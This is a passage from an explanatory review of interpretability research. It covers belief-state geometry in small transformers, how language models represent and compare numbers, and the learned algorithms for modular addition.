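to the residual stream, where v_s is a vector calculated from the token at position s and A_{d,s} is the attention that position d pays to it. For this sum to equal the corrections, v_s must point in the direction in which the token moves the belief, and the attention must shrink by a constant factor with each step of distance. For Mess3 this factor is 1 − 3x, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other states.

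Piotrowski and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on several versions of Mess3. When x was 0.15, attention was multiplied by about 0.55 for each step further back, as the formula requires, and hardly depended on which letters were present. The vectors for the three letters pointed towards the corners of a triangle. After attention, the activations formed a fractal that closely matched the constrained formula and differed from the fractal for exact beliefs. The MLP then stretched and compressed the first fractal into the second. In the two-state example, the MLP would have to turn 0.93 into 0.84 and 1.09 into 0.86.

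The derivation also predicts that one attention head is not enough when x is above 1/3, because the factor 1 − 3x is then negative. At x = 0.5, the source never stays in the same state, so evidence that it was in the first state one step ago is evidence against that state now. The correction has to change sign with each step of distance, but attention weights can't be negative. A network could solve this with two heads whose vectors point in opposite directions, one for even distances and one for odd. Piotrowski and colleagues found that networks with one head predicted worse and formed an incomplete version of the belief geometry, while networks with two heads learned this solution.

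This goes well beyond the usual optimality explanation, because it derives the attention pattern and the vectors as well as the final representation. But the derivation relies on what attention can compute as well as on the optimum, and Piotrowski and colleagues developed the formula after examining the heads and noticing how the attention decayed. The embeddings at the first two positions also point the opposite way from the prediction, and the match gradually worsens when the probability that a state emits its own letter is below 0.2 or above 0.6. The theory predicts the final result of the MLP's reshaping of the fractal, but not how the MLP reshapes it.

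### Splitting the world into parts

Real data may reflect many hidden processes at once, such as the topic of a text and the grammar of its current sentence. Suppose two independent sources each have two states, and an observer assigns the first state a probability of 0.74 for one source and 0.84 for the other. The observer could record a probability for each of the four combinations (0.62, 0.12, 0.22 and 0.04), but the two original numbers contain the same information, because the observer can calculate all four from them. If the sources are connected, two numbers can omit useful information. For example, a probability of 0.5 for each source doesn't show that the two are always in matching states.

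In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether transformers represent several hidden processes jointly or separately. They ran five processes in parallel and combined their outputs into a single token, so each of the 432 tokens stood for one combination. Nothing in the data indicated that the tokens had parts. A joint representation of all five processes would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while separate representations would need two per process, or ten in total.

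Before training, it took about 100 dimensions to cover 95 per cent of the variation in the activations. After training it took 11, compared with the 10 predicted if the network represented the five processes separately and the 135 predicted if it represented them jointly. The five processes occupied nearly perpendicular parts of the residual stream. The result was similar when the residual stream had 480 dimensions, enough for the full joint representation.

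When the processes are independent, both representations allow equally good predictions, so the next-token loss doesn't favor the smaller one. To make the smaller one predict worse, Shai and colleagues then replaced some tokens with random ones, which affects all five processes at once. An ideal observer who suspects that a token is random has to doubt what it implies about every process together, so the observer's beliefs about the processes become connected. The smaller representation keeps these beliefs separate, so it loses the connection and predicts less accurately.

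The networks learned separate representations anyway. At every noise level, the activations shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With a fifth of the tokens replaced, they stayed near ten. With more noise, they later spread into additional dimensions and the predictions improved. Someone who predicted the representation from the optimum alone would have been wrong for much of training.

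Shai and colleagues interpret this as a built-in bias towards splitting the world into parts. Transformers may instead learn to track each process separately first because doing so reduces loss the most early in training, and learn the connections between processes later because those reduce it less. The experiments don't clearly distinguish these explanations. Recurrent networks showed some of the same behaviour, though less clearly in wider networks, so any such bias is not unique to transformers.

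In all these experiments, the theory of ideal prediction was good at identifying what information a network would contain, but much less informative about the form that information would take. The RRXOR beliefs were spread across several layers, attention produced a fractal that an ideal observer would not need, and the networks trained on noisy tokens began with a suboptimal representation. Researchers could explain some of this by adding facts about the architecture and training. This weakens the case for replacement, because even where researchers can calculate the optimum exactly, they still need to know how the network computes to predict its activations in detail. But they learned from the theory which quantities to look for, and few people would have thought to look for a fractal without it.

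### Beyond small models and synthetic data

Any source of text can be described as a hidden Markov model if the model may have infinitely many hidden states, so the theory formally applies to English. But nobody can write down the hidden states of English or calculate an ideal reader's beliefs about them. English would also have far more hidden states than the residual stream has dimensions, as Shai and colleagues noted in 2024, so a language model could represent the beliefs only in compressed form. The theory doesn't yet specify which information the language model should discard.

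Researchers can avoid part of this problem by giving a language model artificial data in its prompt. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, long lists of random numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions closely matched the bell curve. Its activations for bell curves with different averages lay along a curve, and so did those for different spreads.

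When the average suddenly changed from 300 to 700, the model's predicted average adjusted quickly, but its predicted spread first widened and took about 300 numbers to return to the correct value. Sarfati and colleagues also tried to change the predicted average from 300 to 500 by altering the activations. Moving them in a straight line towards the position for 700 made the predicted spread much too wide, while moving them along the curve kept it close to the original. So the model represents something like a belief about the distribution the numbers come from, and changing that representation changes the output. However, unlike in the Mess3 network, the geometry is not linear.

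In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open language models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on sequences from 75 hidden Markov models. The language models' predictions generally approached those of an ideal observer as the sequences became longer. None of the algorithms the researchers compared with the language models matched them across all sources and lengths, so the researchers could not infer a single method from the near-optimal predictions. They also found information in some earlier layers that later layers didn't use.

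In the same study, a one-layer transformer trained on a single source with three hidden states attended mainly to the most recent symbols. Its output weights were almost identical to those of the best linear predictor based on the last eight symbols. A network can therefore predict well by combining a short window of recent symbols, without carrying a belief forward from step to step.

The most realistic test so far uses natural-looking text with a hidden variable added. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had Gemma 2 2B write 400,000 short documents while pushing its activations along one of eight unrelated sparse-autoencoder directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the active one switched to one of its two neighbours after about 20 tokens on average. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter model on this text and fitted a probe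 to the beliefs about which direction was active that an ideal observer would hold if they knew how each direction changes Gemma's word probabilities.

The probe accounted for 49 per cent of the variation in the ideal beliefs. Its most probable direction was correct 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the ideal observer and 12.5 per cent for random guessing. But much of this doesn't depend on learning how the directions follow one another. For a second model, trained on text in which the active direction could jump to any of the others, the probe still accounted for 41 per cent of the variation on the same documents. The two models did equally well on the tokens before a document's first switch, when the ring gives no useful information. This supports the view that the remaining 8 points come from learning the ring.

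Jerpelea did not intervene on the activations, so it is unknown whether the model uses these beliefs to predict the next word. The experiment also shows only that a model can track a variable that someone deliberately added to the text. No one has tested whether large language models track the hidden variables of ordinary writing in the same way.

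## Does efficient coding explain how language models represent numbers?

Numbers are the most direct test of efficient coding in language models. Nobody can list the hidden variables of ordinary writing, but a number's size is explicit in the text, and researchers can count how often each number occurs. The frequency of numbers in text falls roughly as 1/n, so efficient coding predicts logarithmic spacing, with 10 and 20 as far apart in a model's activations as 100 and 200.

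Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, publicly registered the hypotheses and the criteria for passing, then tested this prediction on instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 (about 8 billion parameters) and Mistral (about 7 billion). Cacioli later added a Qwen model of similar size as an exploratory check.

### The spacing of numbers

Cacioli found about six million occurrences of whole numbers from 1 to 1000 in 500,000 web documents, and the frequency of a number n fell as n^(−0.77). Cacioli then put 26 numbers into sentences such as "The number 50 is a quantity", recorded the activations at the number, and measured the distance between the activations for every pair. The study compared three formulas for predicting these distances: the difference between the numbers, the difference between their logarithms, and the difference between their powers n^β.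 The third formula gives even spacing when β is 1 and nearly logarithmic spacing when β is close to 0.

Logarithmic spacing fit better than even spacing at all 16 layers registered for the main test, in both Llama and Mistral. In Llama's best layers it accounted for 83 to 88 per cent of the variation in distances, compared with 14 to 32 per cent for even spacing. Logarithmic spacing also fit better at all 14 main layers in Qwen, though the fit was looser. In Llama and Mistral, the same was true for durations from a second to a year and physical distances from a metre to 1000 kilometres. For numbers, the fitted β was about 0.01 in all three models.

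This clearly rules out even spacing, but the spacing is more logarithmic than the theory predicts. With frequencies proportional to n^(−0.77), the most informative coordinate follows n^0.23, which puts 10 at 18% of the way from 1 to 1000 and 100 at 49%. A code with a β of 0.01 puts them at 33% and 66%. Cacioli considers the frequencies close enough to 1/n, and suggests that models compress numbers so strongly because numbers share the available space with everything else a model represents.

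Training might also favour a different objective. For the measured frequencies, minimising squared percentage errors gives an exponent of 0.08, which is closer to the fitted value. We shouldn't put much weight on these comparisons, because activations may lie along a curve, and straight-line distances would then understate distances along it. Cacioli also warns that the method can't distinguish a logarithm from other smooth compressions.

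Simple sentences probably make the pattern look neater than it is in real text. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, a 2026 paper on Mistral-7B, a linear probe for the logarithm of a number accounted for over 99.8 per cent of the variation on artificial data. For numbers in scientific papers, it accounted for only 51 per cent, with a typical error of 19 per cent of the number. Numbers play many more roles in scientific papers, and the model may use a different direction for each role.

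### From spacing to comparison

Weber's law, a finding from human psychology, holds that the smallest difference people can notice between two quantities is a fixed percentage of their size. A logarithmic code follows this law if its errors are the same size everywhere. Cacioli's second hypothesis was that language models would follow it when they compared quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight".

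Llama's accuracy depended on the ratio between the two quantities, rising from 75 per cent when one was 5 per cent larger to 89 per cent when it was three times as large. Its Weber fraction, the smallest proportional difference it could reliably detect, was 0.20. This is within the usual human range of 0.10 to 0.25, but the uncertainty ran from 0.04 to 0.36. Mistral's accuracy depended on the absolute difference. When the numbers were in digits, Mistral's answers depended on the position of the options, and it scored 50 per cent. Qwen resembled Llama, but the registered hypothesis failed because it required both Llama and Mistral to pass.

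The third hypothesis, that precision would decline as quantities grow, also failed. Precision declined as expected at 31 of 33 layers in Llama, but not in Mistral, and not at any layer in Qwen. The measure is hard to interpret because Cacioli defined precision as the inverse of the distance between the representations of neighbouring test numbers, although a larger distance makes numbers easier to tell apart. The steps between the test numbers were also uneven.

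Cacioli tested whether the models use the spacing by fitting a probe for the logarithm of a number and moving activations along the probe's direction during comparisons. The registered version failed because the models compared digits almost perfectly, which left little room to shift their answers. An exploratory repeat used quantities such as "three dozen". At Llama's layer 5, the probe's direction had 4.1 times as much effect as random directions. At layer 23, where the distances fitted a logarithm best, it had only 1.2 times as much. The contrast was weaker in Mistral, at 2.9 and 2.3 times. Even at Llama's layer 5, the shift was less than three percentage points.

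The probe may also have found the wrong direction. With 4,096 weights and only 26 numbers to fit, many different probes would fit perfectly, and Cacioli's probe did at every layer. Later layers might use magnitude in a way that movement along one straight line can't reveal.

Alternatively, the model may have finished comparing the numbers by layer 23. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) traces how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picks the larger of two two-digit numbers. The activations for the numbers follow a curve, but the model's choice depends on a single direction within them. An attention head in layer 14 copies the first number's magnitude to the position of the second number, where the two magnitudes lie in nearly perpendicular directions. Twelve MLP neurons in layers 14 and 15 then compare the magnitudes, first within narrow ranges and then over the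 whole range.

In one intervention, Hindupur and colleagues have the model choose the larger of 3 and 10, but replace part of the activation for 3 with its value from a run on 60 and 10. The model answers 3, because the inserted magnitude makes it treat the first number as larger and it then gives whatever number is in that position. This is good evidence that the model uses magnitude to compare numbers, although the researchers acknowledge that it may have other ways of reaching the answer. The result of the comparison is available by layer 15 of 28, so changing a number's magnitude after that would probably have little effect, even if the magnitudes are still spaced logarithmically.

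Llama and Mistral compared durations and distances no better than chance, even though the spacing was logarithmic. The items mixed units, as in "5 minutes" and "2 hours", and activations were more alike for different quantities in the same unit than for equal quantities in different units. Cacioli had planned to switch to a single unit if this happened but did not, so the failures may reflect trouble converting units.

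*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) supports that explanation. The researchers asked models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. When two lengths were within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the true difference accounted for only 2 per cent of the variation in Qwen3-4B's preferences. Two cruder cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, together accounted for 76 per cent. Intervening on the differences between numbers and between units also shifted answers more effectively than intervening on a shared scale. The apparently logarithmic scale for durations may therefore come partly from grouping by unit, since seconds, minutes, hours and days are in order of size.

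### Neurons tuned to numbers

Wu and colleagues looked for the predicted code in single neurons. They tested 17 open models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, on the sentence "The number is n" for n from 1 to 40. Every model encoded magnitude strongly. The activity of each model's best neuron correlated with the number at between 0.68 and 0.98, on numbers that the researchers had not used to select that neuron.

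Some of these neurons respond more strongly, or more weakly, as the number grows. Others have a bell-shaped response, like a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that is most active near 18. When Wu and colleagues ranked neurons by how well a straight line fitted their responses, they found no bell-shaped neurons at the top, because a straight line fits a bell badly. When they ranked them by the fit of a quadratic curve, bell-shaped neurons made up 13 to 43 per cent of the top 30 in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models. They were rare at the top in Qwen models, though every model had some. In the Llama, Phi and Mistral families, most bell-shaped neurons also responded similarly to "17" and "seventeen", so they do more than detect particular digits.

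Wu and colleagues conclude that models only partly follow the optimal code, in which a single coordinate rises steadily with the number. But they point out that this coordinate describes a population of neurons, and a population of neurons with bell-shaped responses can be efficient too. In Ganguli and Simoncelli's version of the theory, the neurons' peaks should be densest where values are most common. If the numbers from 1 to 40 occur with frequency proportional to 1/n, more than two fifths of the peaks should be below 5. Wu and colleagues counted a neuron as bell-shaped only if its peak was between 5 and 36, so we can't tell from their percentages whether the peaks are where an efficient code would put them.

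### Digits and waves

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) reports that when Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100, as if it had misread one digit. A model that stored only approximate magnitudes should instead make errors close to the right answer. When the model compared numbers that differ in a single digit, such as 121 and 171, it was wrong 6 per cent of the time if the units differed, 3 per cent if the tens differed and 8 per cent if the hundreds differed. Weber's law would predict the fewest errors when the hundreds differed.

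Levy and Geva proposed that language models represent each digit of a number separately, as a point on a circle. The digit t is at 36t degrees, so 9 is next to 0. Probes built on this idea recovered every digit of a number about 91 per cent of the time in Llama and 92 per cent in Mistral. Most similar probes for other bases succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time, and a probe that put entire numbers on one large circle almost always failed.

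Levy and Geva then moved activations to the opposite side of a digit's circle, which should add or subtract 5. Doing this to the tens digit of 375, for example, should make Llama continue as though it had read 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 per cent of cases and a number close to it in about half. An intervention on a linear code for the whole number succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. The circles therefore affect the model's output, but since many results were inexact, the model may also use other codes, as they acknowledge.

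The circle for the last digit is equivalent to a pair of waves that repeat every 10 numbers. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) built a probe from waves of many lengths. It identified the numbers 0 to 999 almost perfectly from their embeddings in most of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models they tested, and it consistently beat linear and logarithmic probes. In the smallest Llama model, it misread 0, 4, 977 and 999. Adjusting those numbers' embeddings to fit the waves reduced the error rate on additions involving them from 17.6 to 13.0 per cent. But accurate arithmetic evidently doesn't require this pattern in the embeddings, since OLMo 2 32B hardly showed it and got only 0.05 per cent of additions wrong.

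*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) found the waves in later layers as well. When a model got a calculation wrong, the researchers moved its activations towards the wave pattern for the correct answer. This corrected up to 30 per cent of errors in multiplication and 42 per cent in division. The result shows that later layers can use the pattern. It doesn't show that messy waves caused the original errors, because the researchers had to supply the correct answers.

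### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how a model might calculate with such waves. They examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The activations for a number a fitted a combination of a straight line and four circles:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

A line combined with one circle makes a helix, the shape of a spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark also call the version with four circles a helix.

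The sum 27 + 58 can be computed by adding angles. On the circle with T = 10, each step of one is 36 degrees, so 27 is at 7 × 36 = 252 degrees and 58 is at 8 × 36 = 288 degrees. These add up to 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180 degrees, which is the position of 5, so the answer ends in 5. On the circle with T = 100, each step is 3.6 degrees, and the angles add up to 97.2 + 208.8 = 306 degrees, the position of 85. An error of 5 degrees here would leave 84, 85 and 86 all possible, but only 85 would match the position on the T = 10 circle. The straight line distinguishes 85 from 185, which has the same position on every circle.

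To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on one sum and replaced the activation for its first number with the helix's approximation of another number's activation. This raised the score of the new correct answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the other number's real activation. A smooth polynomial curve with the same number of terms raised it by only 3.1. Such a curve can represent magnitude, so addition evidently requires more than magnitude. Removing the helix from the activations impaired addition about as much as removing the activations altogether.

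In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not establish exactly how the MLPs combine the angles. The helix for the sum also explained less of Llama's behaviour than of GPT-J's, so Llama may use additional methods.

### Do these findings conflict?

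The same activations can contain both a logarithmic scale and a set of circles. Suppose one coordinate holds the logarithm of a number and two others hold the circle for its last digit. On the first coordinate, 19 is close to 20, while on the circle, 19 coincides with 29. A method that compares total distances will mostly detect whichever part is larger.

Cacioli's test numbers would also have hidden the circle for the last digit. Of the 17 that were 10 or greater, all but one ended in 0, so those 16 would sit at the same point on the circle. The study found that digits had a much smaller effect than magnitude, but it tested only how many digits each number has. It planned to test for periodic patterns only if the logarithmic and power formulas fitted badly, and they never did. The study is therefore not evidence against the codes that Levy and Geva or Kadlčík and colleagues found.

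The codes also suit different tasks. Comparing two numbers requires knowing their order, which a logarithmic coordinate preserves. Addition requires an exact result, but adding positions on a logarithmic scale gives the logarithm of the product, not the sum. For example, log 27 + log 58 = log 1566. This fits the interventions, in which magnitude controls comparison in Qwen and the helix controls addition in GPT-J.

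The findings do conflict with efficient coding over how much it explains. The derivation of the logarithmic code accounts for the broad spacing but gives no reason to expect circles. A defender could add that exact arithmetic matters too, and that representing numbers as digits protects it from noise. Levy and Geva give the example of a model that stores 120 as a single magnitude. With an error of 1 per cent, the model may read the number as 121, whereas an error of 1 per cent in each digit would leave the number unchanged.

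Kantamneni and Tegmark checked a similar argument by fitting a straight line to GPT-J's number representations and adding numbers by their positions along it. The line fitted closely (R² = 0.997), but for sums up to 100 this method was right less than 20 per cent of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80 per cent of the time. So an optimality explanation is plausible for the circles too. But researchers proposed it after finding the circles, and it shows only that circles are better than a line, not that they are the best possible code.

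A stronger test would change the conditions that are supposed to shape the code. D'Amato, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense*, using networks that compress and reconstruct images of 1 to 50 black squares. They varied how much information the compressed version could hold. As the limit rose, a simple readout could distinguish smaller proportional differences in the number of squares. This supports a link between capacity and precision, but the networks did not process text. Neither this study nor Cacioli's varied how common each number was, so the link between word counts and logarithmic spacing remains a correlation.

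Fu and colleagues manipulated the numbers in training text, although they studied waves rather than logarithmic spacing. They trained transformers with 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text. In one version, they replaced every number with another drawn at random in proportion to how often each number occurs. This preserved the frequencies but destroyed any connection between a number and its context. The embeddings still showed waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, because the frequencies have that pattern. But a linear probe could no longer predict a number's last digit from its embedding better than chance. The derivation of the logarithmic code uses only number frequencies, and in this experiment those frequencies alone produced the waves without making the last digit predictable.

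## Does one optimum allow several representations and algorithms?

The way OLMo 2 32B adds numbers suggests that good performance doesn't always require one particular representation. How much representations and algorithms can vary at an optimum depends on whether optimality requires only good predictions or also small weights and low activity.

### What every optimal predictor must distinguish

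Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, proves which distinctions a language model needs in order to predict the next token as well as possible. The theorem starts from a set of world states, which are facts behind a text that affect what comes next. An encoding gives each world state a code, and may give several states the same one. The lowest loss possible with a given encoding is

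H(Y | C, W) + I(Y; W | C, X),

where Y is the next token, C the context, W the world state and X its code. The first term is the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows the world state, so no encoding can reduce it. The second is the information about the next token that the encoding loses by merging states.

Suppose a story takes place in summer or winter with equal probability, and a character asks whether it is warm outside. The answer is "yes" with probability 0.9 in summer and 0.1 in winter. A model that represents the season can predict the answer with an average loss of 0.47 bits. A model that gives both seasons the same code can at best assign each answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 1 bit. If one training context in a thousand is a question like this, merging the seasons raises the average loss across all training contexts by about 0.0005 bits.

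The second term is zero exactly when states that share a code imply the same next-token probabilities in every training context. An optimal model must therefore give different codes to any two states that imply different probabilities in some training context. It may give the same code to states that don't, and the simplest optimal encoding does. A model with that encoding can fail on new text where states that share a code imply different probabilities.

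The theorem is about the best possible loss and doesn't show that training reaches it. The codes are also only labels, so a network could satisfy the theorem equally well by representing summer and winter as opposite directions, as two points on a curve, or as patterns scattered over hundreds of activations.

### One classifier with three appearances

Some of the remaining freedom affects the methods researchers use to read networks. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, gives each patch a token, and adds a class token. The head, a final readout, computes the answer from the class token. To see where a network detects an elephant, researchers often apply the head to the patch tokens as well. *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) presents a tiny transformer for which this method gives three different pictures of the same optimal classifier.

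Their images are rows of numbers, in which one position holds an object and the others hold random background. Each patch provides some evidence for each class, in the form of a positive number. The optimal classifier adds up the evidence for a class over all patches, takes the logarithm and adds a constant. The transformer does this in three steps:

1. Each patch token starts with its own evidence e for the class, and the class token starts with none.
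2. Attention adds αS to every token, where S is the total evidence from all the patches and α is a number that depends on the weights.
3. The head divides the result by α, takes the logarithm and adds the constant.

The class token contains αS after the second step, so its score is log S whatever the value of α. A patch token contains e + αS, which the head turns into log(e/α + S). Suppose that the object's patch has evidence of 6 for "elephant" and two background patches have evidence of 1 each, so S is 8. With natural logarithms and without the constant, the scores are:

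| α | Class token | Object patch | Background patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.08 | 2.64 | 2.20 |
| −1 | 2.08 | 0.69 | 1.95 |
| 1000 | 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.08 |

All three networks give the same answer with the same confidence for every image, so they have the same loss. But a map of the patch scores would highlight the elephant for the first network, everything except the elephant for the second, and nothing for the third.

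Someone who compared the patch tokens directly would still find the elephant in each case. Attention adds the same amount to every patch token, so the object's token exceeds a background token by 5 whatever α is. The patch tokens also have no effect on the output after the attention step, so the loss doesn't favor any particular arrangement of them. The example is therefore a warning about one method of reading a network, and a fairly mild one about representations in general.

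### Two ways to add on a clock

Schaffer and colleagues chose their weights by hand, but training itself finds different solutions in modular addition, where a sum wraps around when it reaches a fixed number p. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. Researchers have both reverse-engineered networks trained on this task and derived an optimum.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer performs the task. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call the method Clock. The network places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/p, where the whole number k is the circle's frequency. It then adds the two angles, much as some language models seem to add by rotation. Each possible answer c gets the score

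cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

which has its highest value, 1, when c is correct.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the method is imprecise with only one circle, because nearby answers also score highly. If p is 59 and k is 1, an answer off by one scores 0.99. Adding a second circle with k = 17 lowers that answer's total to 0.76, compared with 2 for the correct answer, but an answer off by seven still scores 1.73. Nanda and colleagues found three to eight frequencies in their networks.

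Zhong and colleagues trained similar transformers with p = 59 and found another method, which they call Pizza, in networks whose attention always weighted the two numbers equally. A Pizza network averages the two positions on the circle instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, 2 and 4 are at 60 and 120 degrees, and their midpoint is inside the circle at 90 degrees. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 6 lie on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. To get the answer, the network has to double the line's angle, t. It can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

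The difference between the methods shows in how strongly one circle supports the correct answer:

| Numbers on a 12-hour clock | Answer | Support with Clock | Support with Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 6 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 1 and 5 | 6 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 and 6 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

On a circle of 12 numbers, 0 and 6 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is also the centre, so the midpoint alone can't distinguish a sum of 6 from a sum of 8. With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, and a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right, compared with 91.4 per cent with three circles.

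Both kinds of network reached perfect accuracy, so accuracy could not show which algorithm each had learned. When Zhong and colleagues isolated a circle in the network with equal attention, the Pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for 75 per cent. The architecture seems to influence which method a network learns, as it influenced the shape of belief states. Clock requires multiplication, which attention can perform, while Pizza requires absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. As the researchers gradually replaced learned attention with equal attention, networks switched from Clock to Pizza, and wider networks switched sooner.

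Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers met Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion for circular embeddings. Some of the others placed the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and the researchers left those networks' algorithms for later study.

### Deriving the waves from the largest margin

Reverse engineering showed how particular networks add, but not why they use waves. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) derives the waves from an optimum, the largest possible margin. The margin on one sum is the correct answer's score minus the highest wrong answer's score, and a network's margin is its smallest margin over all sums. Larger weights can increase the margin without improving the solution, so networks have to be compared at the same weight size. Colin Wei and colleagues proved in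 2019 that when training includes a very small penalty on the weights, the best solution has close to the largest possible margin for its weight size.

Morwani and colleagues study a network with one hidden layer, in which each neuron contributes

(u_a + v_b)² w_c

to the score of answer c. The lists u, v and w contain the neuron's weights for each possible first number, second number and answer. Any such list is a sum of waves of different frequencies. The neuron's average contribution to the margin is proportional to a sum over frequencies, in which each term is the product of the strengths of that frequency in u, v and w.

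The best neuron uses a single frequency, because splitting its weight lowers the total of this product across frequencies. If a neuron puts all its weight into one frequency, with a strength of 1 in each list, the product is 1. If it splits the same amount of weight equally between two frequencies, each strength falls to 0.71 and each product to 0.35, for a total of 0.71.

The best network as a whole uses every frequency. With p = 59 there are 29 frequencies, and when all contribute equally, the correct answer scores 29 and every wrong answer scores −0.5. With only two circles, a wrong answer scored much closer to the correct one.

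This optimality result is unusually strong because it proves that any network with the largest margin has these features, provided it has enough neurons. Other networks of the same kind can answer every sum correctly without using clean waves, but their margins are smaller. The networks that Morwani and colleagues trained approached the largest margin, used all the frequencies, and had almost exactly one frequency per neuron.

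The optimum still doesn't determine the weights. Each neuron's three waves can be shifted by any amounts, as long as the shifts of u and v add up to the shift of w. The theorem also doesn't determine how many neurons share a frequency. It doesn't cover attention, so it can't be used to predict whether a transformer will use Clock or Pizza. Morwani and colleagues also started from the waves that Nanda and colleagues had found by reverse engineering, and presented their work as an explanation of why networks learn them.

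*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) derives the same waves for a similar network without assuming that the network reaches an optimum. It derives them from the course of training, during which the network learns one wave after another. The paper also lists several competing accounts, including one based on the largest margin, and treats a precise explanation as an open problem.

### How many frequencies?

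The transformers that Nanda and colleagues studied used no more than eight frequencies, contrary to the prediction that networks use every one. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that the number of frequencies depends on the architecture. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings learned all of them, as the theorem predicts. Adding trainable embeddings or a second hidden layer sharply reduced the number, which grew only with the logarithm of p.

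McCracken and colleagues prove that about this many randomly chosen frequencies are usually enough to separate the correct answer clearly from the others. The probability of a wrong answer falls exponentially as a network adds frequencies, so adding more soon improves the loss very little. A network can therefore have an almost perfect loss while its representation is far from the one with the largest margin.

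More training can close this gap. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, trained two-layer transformers with p = 53, which allows 26 frequencies. The networks generalised after about 800 passes through the data, using several frequencies. With continued training to 20,000 passes under weight decay, the number of frequencies rose towards 26. When Schiffman switched weight decay off once the networks could generalise, they kept only a few frequencies.

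Weight decay can make a representation larger because it penalises the squares of the weights. If one frequency is used at strength 1, the penalty is 1² = 1. If two equally useful frequencies are used at strength 0.5 each, the penalty is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Spreading the same total strength over all the frequencies reduces the penalty further.

So transformers do seem to approach a similar optimum, but only long after they have learned the task. We would still have to examine an ordinary trained network's internals to know which frequencies it uses.

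### One algorithm at a higher level

McCracken and colleagues also argue that Clock, Pizza and the methods simpler networks use are versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which is about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, if a whole number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder rules out most candidates, and only 10 fits both.

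A network can do something similar even when p is a prime such as 59 and has no smaller factors to divide by. A neuron with a given frequency is active only if the answer is in a group of numbers close together on that frequency's circle. Neurons with other frequencies respond to other groups, and the correct answer is the number in all the groups. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in networks with one to four layers, with and without attention.

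Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* and argue that the Clock method doesn't occur in practice. They downloaded networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of Clock and Pizza, grouped the MLP neurons by frequency, and examined the shape formed by each group's inputs. Adding angles exactly would place all pairs with the same sum at one point on a ring, whereas averaging positions would fill in a disc. The inputs formed a disc in both networks, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation.

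The reason lies in how these neurons combine the two numbers. The input to each is approximately

cos(θ_a + φ) + cos(θ_b + φ′),

where θ_a and θ_b are the numbers' angles and φ and φ′ are fixed shifts. If the two shifts are equal in every neuron, the inputs depend only on the sum of the two positions, and they form a disc. If the shifts are unrelated, the inputs preserve both positions separately and form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, in four dimensions. A simpler network that received the two embeddings side by side learned the torus.

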